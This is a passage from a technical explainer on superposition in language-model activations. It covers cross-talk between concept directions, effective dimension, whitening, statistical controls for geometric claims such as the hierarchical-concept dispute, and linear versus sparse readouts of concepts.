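and the smallest possible sum is 1/h_i − 1. Statisticians call h_i the leverage of concept i. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the concepts add up to d. If they are all equal to d/N, the average cross-talk is exactly at the floor. If they are unequal it is higher, mainly because of the concepts with the least leverage.

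The ratio of average squared cross-talk to the floor ranged from 1.0000 to 1.0005 for seven sets of random vectors. For 40 published matrices (24 sparse autoencoder dictionaries and 16 weight matrices from inside a language model), with widths from 576 to 4,096, it ranged from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Each matrix had a higher ratio than random vectors of the same shape, so the trained directions were slightly worse than random ones for linear reading.

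The average effect is small. A ratio of 1.2 raises the standard deviation of cross-talk by about 10%, from 0.156 to about 0.17 in the running example. The effect is larger for the worst-placed concepts. The researchers also calculated the smallest number of active concepts at which, for some concept, every readout that compares a weighted sum with a threshold must fail on some combination. For the published matrices this number was between 13 and 45, which was 4 to 40 lower than for the matching random vectors. It describes the worst concept in the worst combination, so typical readings can still succeed with many more active concepts.

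Training a sparse autoencoder might produce unequal leverage whatever the data. One check uses dictionaries that EleutherAI trained, with the same recipe, on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy with random weights. The ratios were 1.0038 to 1.0065 for the random copy and higher for the trained model in all ten layers. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model learned, although this is a single pair of models. The ratio also varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer, while in one layer of a Pythia model it stayed between 1.067 and 1.075 as the dictionary grew from 5 to 85 entries per dimension.

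A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the arrangement is good, either. Borobia and colleagues construct a set of directions by repeating the d perpendicular axes of the space several times. All the leverages are equal, so the ratio is exactly 1, but each concept has exact duplicates that no readout can distinguish from it. The mean largest overlap would reveal these duplicates. The ratio also counts dictionary entries that never become active, so two dictionaries that work identically can have different ratios.

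### Fewer effective dimensions than the width

The random values in the tables assume that directions spread evenly over all d dimensions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reviews earlier findings that activations cluster in a narrow cone and that a few dimensions have disproportionately large variance, often linked to token frequency. Output token vectors are also spread unevenly. In the models the paper lists, the largest eigenvalue of these vectors' covariance matrix is about 2,600 to 284,000 times the smallest.

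A common way to summarise this is the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the activations along their principal axes (the perpendicular directions along which they vary independently), it is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2}$$

The participation ratio (PR) equals d if the variance is equal in all directions and 1 if a single direction has all of it, as *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains. It is a natural replacement for d because of its relation to overlap. If concept strengths vary independently and two concepts are picked at random, each with probability proportional to the variance it contributes, their mean squared overlap is exactly 1/PR, including cases where both picks are the same concept.

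Suppose the layer in the running example has a participation ratio of 1,000. The table compares this with the even case. For simplicity, the right-hand column treats the layer as if it had 1,000 equally used dimensions.

| Quantity, for N = 300,000 | 4,096 dimensions | 1,000 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical overlap | 0.0156 | 0.0316 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.074 | 0.149 |
| Cross-talk, k = 100 | 0.156 | 0.316 |
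| Cross-talk, k = 300 | 0.271 | 0.548 |
| Absent concepts that read above 0.5, k = 100 | about 200 | about 17,000 |

Cross-talk doubles, the number of false readings above 0.5 grows more than eightyfold, and the layer becomes as crowded as SynthSAEBench-16k. A researcher who compared a measured nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.12 with 0.074 would suspect that the two concepts were related, but 0.12 is unremarkable in 1,000 dimensions.

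The participation ratio is a crude summary because very different distributions of variance can give the same value. If 4,095 directions vary equally and one more accounts for 2.8% of the total variance, the ratio is about 1,000. A concept whose direction is orthogonal to the high-variance one still has almost the same cross-talk as if all 4,096 directions varied equally. If the variance is instead spread evenly over only 1,000 directions, the ratio is also 1,000, but every concept has higher cross-talk. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a second statistic that separates these cases, the smallest number of principal axes that hold 90% of the variance. It would be about 3,700 in the first case and 900 in the second.

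The effective dimension also changes from layer to layer. In preliminary measurements, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) found that activations became lower-dimensional in intermediate layers and partly expanded again near the output, so a value measured at one layer doesn't apply to another.

Individual concepts can also have less cross-talk than average. Acharya and colleagues located 27 concept directions, such as male–female and country–capital, in 17 models. The directions lay disproportionately where the output token vectors vary least. Dictionary entries for the same concepts showed this pattern in three models, and linear probes showed it in two. In another model, the probes were only 50% accurate for 25 of the 27 concepts, so the researchers left it out of their claims about probes. If activations also vary little in those directions, these concepts would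 have less cross-talk than estimated from the participation ratio. The variance of the activations along a concept's readout vector is easy to compute, and for a concept that is usually absent, it estimates cross-talk better than any formula based on an effective d.

### Whitening

Whitening is a change of coordinates that makes activations vary equally in every direction. The researcher collects activations from a large sample of text, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix C, and replaces each activation x with

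$$x' = C^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

Whitening maps a concept direction w to C^(−1/2)w. Reading the concept in the new coordinates is the same as applying C⁻¹w to the original activation after subtracting the mean. If all concepts contribute equal, independent variance, C is proportional to WWᵀ, and C⁻¹w is Borobia and colleagues' best linear readout up to a scale factor. If a single direction has very high variance, whitening scales it down and recovers nearly all 4,096 dimensions. If 3,096 of the directions have no variance, whitening recovers none of them.

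When the largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance is 10,000 times the smallest, whitening stretches the lowest-variance direction, including any noise in it, by a factor of 100 relative to the highest-variance direction. Researchers usually limit this by adding a small constant to every eigenvalue before inverting, but the result then depends on the constant. Whitening also changes the angles between concept directions, so overlaps measured before and after whitening are not comparable. The network's later layers work on the original activations, so whitened overlaps describe interference in the researcher's readout, not in the network's own computation.

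Gains from whitening also need a control. Acharya and colleagues tested whether whitening with the covariance of the output token vectors helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, it beat a plain alignment 50.3% of the time. A control that kept the true eigenvalues but used randomly chosen axes beat the plain alignment 51.0% of the time. The experiment tested transfer between languages rather than readout, but the same control would be a useful check on any claim that whitening improves a readout.

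### Whether large models use superposition at all

The MIT researchers regard their token measurements as confirmation that language models are in strong superposition. The output layer does have more token vectors than dimensions, but that is because the designers chose a vocabulary larger than the width. This doesn't show that a middle layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but superposition need not be the cause. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every concept. Random starting weights can place several concepts on one neuron, and training can leave them there. Barez and colleagues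 also point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. Templeton and colleagues, whose dictionaries are among the best-known evidence for superposition, describe the toy models as proving only that it occurs "in at least some situations".

The millions of active entries in those dictionaries are weaker evidence than they look, because an entry can stand for a combination of concepts. A network with 100 directions for languages and 100 for document types uses 200 directions, but a dictionary could give each of the 10,000 pairs, such as "French contract", its own entry. Instead of counting entries, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations to estimate how many neurons the layer would need to carry the same concepts without interference. By its definition, the layer is in superposition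 if this estimate exceeds its actual width. The estimate can be computed for real networks, but it still depends on the autoencoder having found the right concepts.

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that would allow a direct test. It requires that the concept directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every concept's strength to a stated accuracy. A layer that meets both conditions with more concepts than dimensions represents more concepts than orthogonal directions would allow. For a middle layer with 4,096 dimensions, this would mean recovering at least 4,097 distinct concepts, none of them merely a combination of others. The main difficulty is showing that the concepts are distinct.

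Superposition is still the most plausible explanation of how the middle layers represent concepts, because a model has to distinguish so many things, but the evidence there is indirect. This uncertainty has little effect on the estimate of cross-talk, which hardly depends on the number of concepts, N. Even a network with fewer concepts than dimensions can have overlapping directions, since nothing in training requires them to be orthogonal.

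## Telling accidental overlap from overlap that carries meaning

Suppose a researcher compares every pair of the 300,000 concept directions in the running example and finds that "is in French" and "mentions cheese" overlap by 0.1. Whether this overlap is evidence that the network has learned something about France depends on how the researcher came to look at this pair.

### Searching for a pair and naming one in advance

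For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, an overlap of 0.1 is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. About one random pair in 7 billion has an overlap at least that large, positive or negative. If a researcher chose to compare "French" and "cheese" before measuring any overlaps and then found one of 0.1, chance would be a very poor explanation for it.

The layer has 45 billion pairs, though. If all the directions were random, about six pairs would overlap by 0.1 or more, and fewer than one arrangement in 500 would have none. A search through all the pairs will therefore find a few even if the network has learned nothing about how the concepts are related. The apparent link between French and cheese is little evidence that their overlap carries meaning, because people can often think of a connection for at least one of six arbitrary pairs.

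The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. The table shows the result for four searches of different sizes, with an accepted error rate of 5%.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Chance that a random pair exceeds 0.1 somewhere in the search | Overlap needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair named in advance | 1 | 1 in 7 billion | 0.031 |
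| One named concept with all others | 299,999 | 1 in 24,000 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 named concepts with one another | 499,500 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.083 |
| All concepts with one another | 45 billion | over 99% | 0.111 |

The overlap needed to stand out from chance rises slowly as the search covers more pairs, so even a wide search can distinguish large overlaps from accidental ones. A pair at 0.3 is well beyond chance however the researcher found it. Counting the large overlaps also helps estimate what share are accidental. If 600 pairs exceeded 0.1 where chance predicts six, about 1% of them would be accidents, although the count would not show which ones.

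All of this assumes that directions spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. If the layer has only 1,000 effective dimensions, about one random pair in 650 has an overlap above 0.1, which amounts to about 70 million pairs in the layer. An overlap above 0.1 is then only moderate evidence of a meaningful relationship, even for a pair chosen in advance. A wrong assumption about the geometry can cause larger errors than failing to correct for the number of pairs searched.

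### Hierarchies and polytopes

Claims about geometry often concern a whole pattern of angles, and it is harder to work out what pattern chance would produce. The best-documented dispute over such a claim began with *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied the output token vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model with 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens. It whitened these vectors using their own covariance and defined a concept by the set of tokens that have it, so "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is below another in the hierarchy if its tokens are a subset of the other's.

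They started from what a concept vector should do. Adding the animal vector to the final activation should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. They proved that if such a vector exists, it has the same dot product with every animal token. This gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction, and it follows that

$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

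The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus an extra part at right angles to it. The animal and mammal vectors overlap strongly, even though Park and colleagues' result is often summarized as "hierarchical concepts are orthogonal." If the extra parts for mammal and bird are as long as the animal vector and orthogonal to each other, the overlap is 0.71 between animal and mammal and 0.5 between mammal and bird. Park and colleagues also represented a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as a polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the four vectors.

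To test this, they took 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories and subcategories. For each group, they fitted a vector that had about the same dot product with every token in the group and separated those tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero across the hierarchy, as the equation requires.

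They also calculated the effect of adding a plant-to-animal direction to the final activation. It raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. In the last layer, this change is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so the calculation measures the same geometry again and doesn't show how earlier layers use the concepts.

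### The objection from random vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis on concepts that should not show the pattern. The word lists, given in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, covered six emotions, including joy and sadness, and five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin". In their plots, joy looked orthogonal to sadness, as Park and colleagues had shown for animals, and the nonsense categories formed polytopes too. Random data gave similar plots. In the abstract of *Intricacies*, they call the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

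Their explanation is that whitening pushes the token vectors towards being orthogonal. To see why this matters, suppose the space had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, so that whitening could make all token vectors orthogonal and of length 1. The vector that fits a group of words is then the average of their token vectors. Let the parent group be the five nonsense words above and the child group be the first three of them.

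If a parent concept's vector is the average of five orthogonal unit word vectors, and a child's is the average of three of those five, the parent's dot product with itself is 5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/5, and its dot product with the child is 3 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. The parent vector is therefore exactly orthogonal to the child vector minus the parent vector, even if the words are unrelated. The same holds whenever the child's words are a subset of the parent's. The vectors for 256,000 tokens cannot all be orthogonal in 2,048 dimensions, but the cosine between two random vectors would typically be only about 0.022 in magnitude.

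The tips of any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and the tips of four vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always form a tetrahedron. Finding either polytope therefore gives a researcher no information about the categories.

### The authors' answer

Park, the first author of the criticised paper, replied that the emotion plot used the plane through the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, without fitting a vector for joy. When he fitted vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists, the two had a cosine of 0.22. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the sadness and joy vectors was 0.68, so the two emotions do not behave like parent and child.

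An overlap of 0.22 is about ten times the typical random value in 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues' theory implies a positive overlap between two kinds of emotion because they share a parent, although the critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The overlap may also arise because most of the vocabulary is not ordinary English words, so any two lists of ordinary English words might overlap after whitening. The 0.68 is weaker evidence, because two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

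Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the second version of the paper added several. The first baseline replaced each concept's true parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moved the cosines far from zero. If the child and the random "parent" were orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71, because the child minus the "parent" contains the whole "parent" with a minus sign. High dimension alone therefore cannot produce the reported zeros, which require the child's vector to contain the parent's.

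Shared words can produce near-zero cosines even when the vectors carry no meaning. In the second baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps every child group inside its parent group. The cosines stayed near zero. The critics were right on this point, because the first version of the test would have passed on the shuffled vectors too.

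The researchers then fitted each concept on its own random 70% of its words, so that a child's words were no longer all included in its parent's. With shuffled vectors the cosine moved to about −0.2, but with the real vectors it stayed near zero. The calculation with orthogonal token vectors gives −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a third, so −0.2 is about what shared words alone would produce. The real vectors also contain a component that mammal words share with other animal words.

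Two further results hold up against the shuffled control. A vector fitted on 70% of a group's words gave the remaining 30% values close to the predicted one, but the values were close to zero with shuffled vectors. Testing on held-out words is essential because, with 2,048 dimensions and a hundred or so words, some vector will fit any list perfectly. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also overlapped substantially in the real data but were nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) showed this control beside the real overlaps in a conference talk on the paper. They kept the polytope claim, though the baselines offer little support for it.

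### Where the hierarchy comes from

The surviving pattern could come from word co-occurrence and need not be something the model uses to handle hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observed that words close together in WordNet occur near each other more often in text, an effect that falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They calculated the word vectors that this statistic alone would produce. The main axes of those vectors separate broad branches first, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish.

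Gemma-2B's output token vectors matched this prediction much better with their real labels than with randomly reassigned ones. Nava and Wyart also repeated the parent–child test with independent 70% samples. The cosines were close to zero both for Gemma and for vectors built only from their fitted co-occurrence curve, while shuffling the parents gave clearly different values. Their model doesn't make the cosines exactly zero even without noise, so we should expect word statistics to produce approximate rather than exact orthogonality.

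Overlap between mammal and bird vectors is therefore good evidence that the model's vectors reflect a relationship in language, but not that the model computes with orthogonal components. Park and colleagues' whitening method applies only to the final layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method cannot handle concepts that take more than one token, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player.

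### Overlap that helps the network

Chance and fitting methods can make overlap look meaningful when it isn't. The opposite mistake is to dismiss all overlap as noise, and the word-record network of Prieto and colleagues shows how overlap can help instead. They trained it on about 1.6 million examples, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each concept was the presence of one word, so they knew every concept. The network's estimate of word i was

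$$\hat{s}_i = \max\Big(0,\; |w_i|^2 s_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, s_j + b_i\Big)$$

where b_i is a learned constant and the directions can have any length. The sum is the cross-talk.

Under one definition, a set of concepts is superposed if each overlaps with at least one other and some decoder can recover all of them to within a chosen error. A concept is in linear superposition if a linear decoder is accurate enough, and in non-linear superposition if the decoder needs a non-linear step. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues mostly show the non-linear kind, in which setting negative values to zero removes cross-talk between concepts.

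An example of the linear kind is two words that always appear together, as "Hong" and "Kong" nearly do. A network can store both in one dimension, each with length 0.71, so that their overlap is 1, the largest possible. When both are present, each word's own term contributes 0.5 and the cross-talk from the other contributes 0.5, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues prove more generally that if the strengths vary in at most d independent ways, a linear network can rebuild all of them exactly, and the cross-talk on each concept is proportional to that concept's own strength.

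This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions add up to d, whereas they add up to roughly the number of concepts when the network keeps concepts apart and filters out the cross-talk. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between concepts that occur together. In the word experiment, clusters of verbs, names and sports terms were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions made them reappear.

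The circular arrangement of the months comes from the text. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the raw word records already gives the circle. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, though no month was orthogonal to all the others. December adds to the estimate for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

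Both kinds of superposition can occur in the same network, even for the same word. "Beatles" was too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself, and the network's estimate of it was close to useless when it was the only word present. In real passages its R² was above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative constant and the cut-off at zero suppressed the false signal. A researcher who reads "Beatles" with a plain dot product, which has no cut-off, would get a raised value from a passage about the band members. With R² = 0.5 as the threshold, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition.

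These arrangements depend on the number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with twelve concepts whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions, in opposite pairs with 6 to 10, and orthogonally with 12. In the word network, as the number of dimensions grew, the months became orthogonal before the Roman numerals did. Two concepts can therefore be related even if their directions are orthogonal.

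Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the position of one US city relative to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network's vectors for the cities still formed a map, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy on the task from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. The network had learned to compute with latitude and longitude, so its map, unlike the circle of months, does not come from crowding or from words that occur together. Both results come from very small networks, though.

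### Controls for a geometric claim

Each of these controls removes one explanation for a pattern of overlaps.

1. Random vectors with matched covariance. Draw as many random vectors as there are concept directions, with the same mean and covariance, rescale them to length 1 and repeat the measurement. If the pattern disappears, neither the number of dimensions nor their uneven use explains it. The mean squared overlap depends almost entirely on the covariance, so the random vectors will reproduce it automatically. The control is informative only for other statistics, such as nearest neighbours or particular pairs. It is also strict, because real clusters contribute to the covariance that the random vectors copy.

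2. An untrained network. Run the whole procedure, including any probe or dictionary, on a network with the same design and random weights. If the pattern disappears, the architecture and the fitting method did not create it. Text fed through random weights still has its own statistics, so a pattern that survives may come from the input.

3. Shuffled labels. Keep the size and nesting of the groups but assign the vectors to words at random. This rules out patterns that follow from how the researcher built the groups, such as the subsets in the dispute over hierarchies. The groups also need separate samples of words and some held-out words, or fitting alone can make nonsense look structured.

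4. A second training seed. Train the network again from different random starting weights and measure the same pairs. An accidental overlap depends on where the directions happened to land, so it should not recur. This also solves the problem of searching: the French–cheese pair, found among 45 billion in the first network, is a pair named in advance in the second. At 0.05 or more in the second network, it would have about a 0.14% chance of being an accident. The researcher has to match concepts across the two networks by the inputs that activate them, since the directions themselves are not comparable. Patterns caused by the training text or by the fitting method will recur, so this control cannot rule them out. The same comparison is useful for connections between concepts, which are harder to measure.

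5. A check on whether the two concepts occur together. Count the inputs that contain both and compare the count with what independent concepts would give. A high count suggests an overlap like that of December and Christmas, which helps the network and reflects the text. If the concepts almost never meet, that alone may explain the overlap, which then doesn't imply a similar meaning. If they meet about as often as independence predicts, what remains is accident or a shared quantity like the cities' coordinates, and the other controls have to separate these.

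The last check needs a lot of text. If 100 of 300,000 concepts are active at each position, the average concept is active at one position in 3,000, and two such concepts, if independent, are active together at about one position in 9 million. A sample of a million tokens would probably contain no such position, so finding none would not show that the concepts occur together less often than chance. A researcher needs about 90 million tokens to expect ten joint occurrences. The labels should come from the text rather than from readings along the two directions, because overlap raises both readings when only one concept is present.

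## Reading concepts whose directions are known

Suppose a researcher has the directions of all 300,000 concepts in the running example and trusts them. The way to read a concept that takes the least computation is the dot product of the activation with the concept's own direction. A linear probe, which is fitted separately, can take the dot product with any other vector instead. Comparing either dot product with a threshold classifies the concept as present or absent. The most powerful method reads all the concepts together by searching for the smallest set of them that explains the whole activation.

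### Probes that cancel an overlap

A probe can remove cross-talk by pointing in a different direction from the concept it reads. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not orthogonal. They give each concept a probe vector orthogonal to the other concept's direction.

For example, suppose cat and happy have the directions that French and contract had in the first example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. The cat probe, (1, −0.75), has a dot product of 1 with the cat direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the happy direction. The happy probe, (0, 1.25), has a dot product of 0 with the cat direction and 1 with the happy direction. With cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1, the activation is again (2.6, 0.8), and its dot products with the concept directions are 2.6 and 2.2, but its dot products with the probes are exactly 2 and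 1.

Garg and colleagues also show that a probe can be almost at right angles to the concept direction it reads. They start from nearly orthogonal vectors, then add one long vector to every concept direction and a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to everything else, to every probe. The concept directions become almost parallel to each other, but the readings stay accurate because the long vectors add almost nothing to the dot product of any probe with any concept direction. This only works with long vectors. If directions and probes all have lengths near 1, accurate readings require each probe to lie close to its own concept's direction.

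Length has a price. The cat probe (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it amplifies any noise in the activation by 25% compared with the cat direction. For two concepts that overlap by ρ, the shortest probe that cancels the overlap exactly has length

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

which is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 for an overlap of 0.99.

### Why probes run out of room

If we add a third concept to the plane, "mentions a dog" with direction (−0.8, 0.6), the cat probe can't cancel the cross-talk from both happy and dog. The dog direction's dot product with the cat direction is −0.8, but with the cat probe it is −1.25, so cancelling happy has made the cross-talk from dog worse. The probe has only two components, and the requirements to read cat correctly and cancel happy determine both.

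In d dimensions a probe has d numbers, so it can read its own concept correctly and exactly ignore at most d − 1 others with independent directions. In the running example, that is 4,095 of the other 299,999 concepts. If V is the matrix with the probe vectors as columns, the entry in row i and column j of VᵀW is the response of probe i to concept j. To read every combination of concepts perfectly, VᵀW would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank N, but VᵀW has rank at most d.

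A probe can still cancel a few concepts with little increase in cross-talk from the rest. If the directions are random, a probe that cancels m arbitrary concepts has about as much cross-talk from the others as if the layer had d − m dimensions. Cancelling ten very common concepts raises this cross-talk by about 0.1%, and cancelling 3,000 nearly doubles it. Cancelling a concept's closest neighbours raises it more, because the probe has to avoid many directions that lie unusually close to the one it reads. Cancelling the 410 or so concepts that overlap a given one by more than 0.05 would make the cross-talk from all the others about 1.5 times as large. Only concepts that are often or strongly active are therefore worth cancelling.

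A probe fitted on labelled examples makes this trade automatically, since it learns to cancel only what caused the most error in those examples. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested what happens when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. In their smallest case, three concepts share two dimensions, and two concepts are active at a time. The training data pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. A probe that fits the training data well can then fail badly on the missing pair. In larger versions with up to 500 artificial concepts, linear probes classified about 83% of the held-out combinations correctly, compared with about 97% for a sparse search that used the true directions.

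### The best a linear reading can do

Shi and colleagues compare the dot product with the best possible linear readout in the hardest setting for both. All N strengths vary independently around zero with the same variance σ², the activation contains nothing else, and the directions form a tight frame. The expected squared errors, added up over all the concepts, are

$$\text{dot product: } \sigma^2\,\frac{N(N-d)}{d} \qquad\qquad \text{best linear readout: } \sigma^2 (N-d)$$

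The dot product's error is σ² times the total squared overlap, which is smallest for a tight frame. The best linear readout has error because VᵀW has rank at most d, and the closest matrix of rank d differs from the N × N identity matrix by a total squared difference of N − d. Its error is therefore σ²(N − d). For a tight frame, the dot product's error is N/d times as large, or 73 times in the running example.

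Neither readout is accurate. The dot product has an error of about 72σ² per concept and the best linear readout about 0.986σ², while always answering zero would give an error of σ². The best linear readout thus explains only 1.4% of a concept's variance.

The factor of 73 also exaggerates the difference between the two readouts. For a tight frame, the best linear readout is the dot product divided by 73. Dividing every reading by the same number reduces the squared error but doesn't change which activations have the highest readings, so the two readouts are equally good at detecting whether a concept is present. The size of a probe's output can be misleading, though, because the output of a least-squares probe of this kind would rise by only 0.014 when its concept appears at strength 1.

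These errors look hopelessly large because they are measured relative to the variance of a concept that is nearly always absent. A concept present at strength 1 in one activation out of 3,000 has a variance of about 0.00033. A mean squared error 72 times that is 0.024, and its square root, 0.155, is the typical cross-talk when 100 concepts are active. A present concept therefore still reads about 1 and an absent one about 0, give or take 0.155.

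Borobia and colleagues distinguish reconstructing the strength of each concept from deciding whether the concept is present. No linear readout can reconstruct every strength exactly when the number of concepts N is larger than the number of dimensions d. Deciding which concepts are present is easier, and a linear readout followed by a threshold can do it without error if few enough concepts are active.

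### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest example of this gap, from Shi and colleagues, has one dimension. The concept "is in French" has direction +1 and "mentions a dog" has direction −1, so the activation x is the strength of "is in French" minus the strength of "mentions a dog". Each concept is independently present at strength 1 with probability p.

A readout with a cut-off at zero works well. It takes x as the strength of French if x is positive and −x as the strength of dog if x is negative. This is exactly right when neither or only one concept is present. It fails when both are, because they cancel and x is 0, which happens with probability p². The share of each concept's variance that it explains is

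$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

or 89% when p is 10% and 99% when p is 1%.

No linear readout explains more than half the variance in French, however rare the concepts are. French and dog contribute equally to the variation in x, and a linear readout responds the same way to a fall in x caused by a dog as to one caused by the absence of French. The best linear estimate of French is p + x/2. With p = 1%, the estimate is 0.51 for a French text without a dog, −0.49 for an English text with a dog and 0.01 for an English text without a dog.

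A threshold of 0.25 on these estimates would sort the three cases correctly, so an R² of one half doesn't mean that the activation has lost half the information about French. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that a low score for a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean the concept is missing from the activation.

### Three concepts in a plane

The next example has three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair overlaps by −0.5. The table gives the dot product of the activation with each direction.

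| Strengths of A, B, C | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every active concept has strength 1, a threshold of 0.25 identifies the active concepts correctly whenever at most two are active. It can fail when the strengths are unequal, as in the third row, where it misses B.

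A joint search recovers the third row exactly if strengths are never negative. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the activation lies in the sector between A and B. The activation's two coordinates give two equations for the strengths of A and B, and the solution is 1 and 0.4. If negative strengths were allowed, A at 0.6 and C at −0.4 would produce the same activation.

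When all three concepts are active, no readout can determine their strengths. Three equal strengths cancel out, as noted earlier, so adding the same amount to all three does not change the activation. For example, strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same activation as 2, 1 and 0. The error of any readout can be as large as the amount common to all three, which has no upper limit. More computation or training data would not help, because the activation contains no information about this amount.

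Borobia and colleagues calculate when a threshold must fail for any given set of directions. A threshold on a weighted sum divides the space with a flat boundary, so it must fail if some average of activations that contain the concept equals some average of activations that lack it. For each concept, a linear programme (an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for which fast methods exist) finds the smallest number of active concepts at which this happens. That number is 3 in the plane above. In the running example it cannot be much above half of d, or about 2,048, however the directions are arranged. The calculation also needs a minimum strength for a concept to count as present, because no threshold can separate absent concepts from arbitrarily weak ones. The computation grows quickly with the size of the network. Borobia and colleagues could run the programme for every concept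 in networks of 50 dimensions but not in networks of 400, and one concept in the running example would need about 600,000 variables.

### Searching for the sparsest explanation

The search in the plane is a small case of compressed sensing. The activation provides d measurements of an unknown list of N strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. The aim is to find the smallest set of concepts whose directions, weighted by their strengths, add up to the activation. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 10³⁹⁰ ways to choose 100 concepts out of 300,000.

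Matching pursuit is a fast substitute that adds one concept at a time. It finds the direction with the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that concept's contribution, and repeats on what is left. The common "orthogonal" version also refits the strengths of all the concepts chosen so far at each step.

In the first example, French is at (1, 0), contract at (0.6, 0.8) and dog at (−0.8, 0.6). For an English contract with activation (1.8, 2.4), the search picks contract at strength 3. That accounts for the whole activation, so French gets a strength of 0 instead of its dot product of 1.8. For a French contract with activation (2.6, 0.8), the search picks French first. The remainder, (0, 0.8), fits contract better than dog, so the search picks contract next. Refitting the two chosen concepts together gives their true strengths, 2 for French and 1 for contract.

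Basis pursuit considers all the concepts together. Among all the lists of strengths that reproduce the activation exactly, it chooses the one with the smallest total size:

$$\text{minimise } |s_1| + \dots + |s_N| \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_1 w_1 + \dots + s_N w_N = x$$

This is a linear programme, and under the right conditions its solution is also the sparsest one. The French contract shows why conditions are needed. French at 2 and contract at 1 produce the activation (2.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 3. French at 3.67 and dog at 1.33 produce the same activation, with a total of 5. Basis pursuit returns the first combination because its total is smaller, so it would misread a French text about a dog if the true strengths were 3.67 and 1.33. No readout could distinguish the two texts, since their activations are identical.

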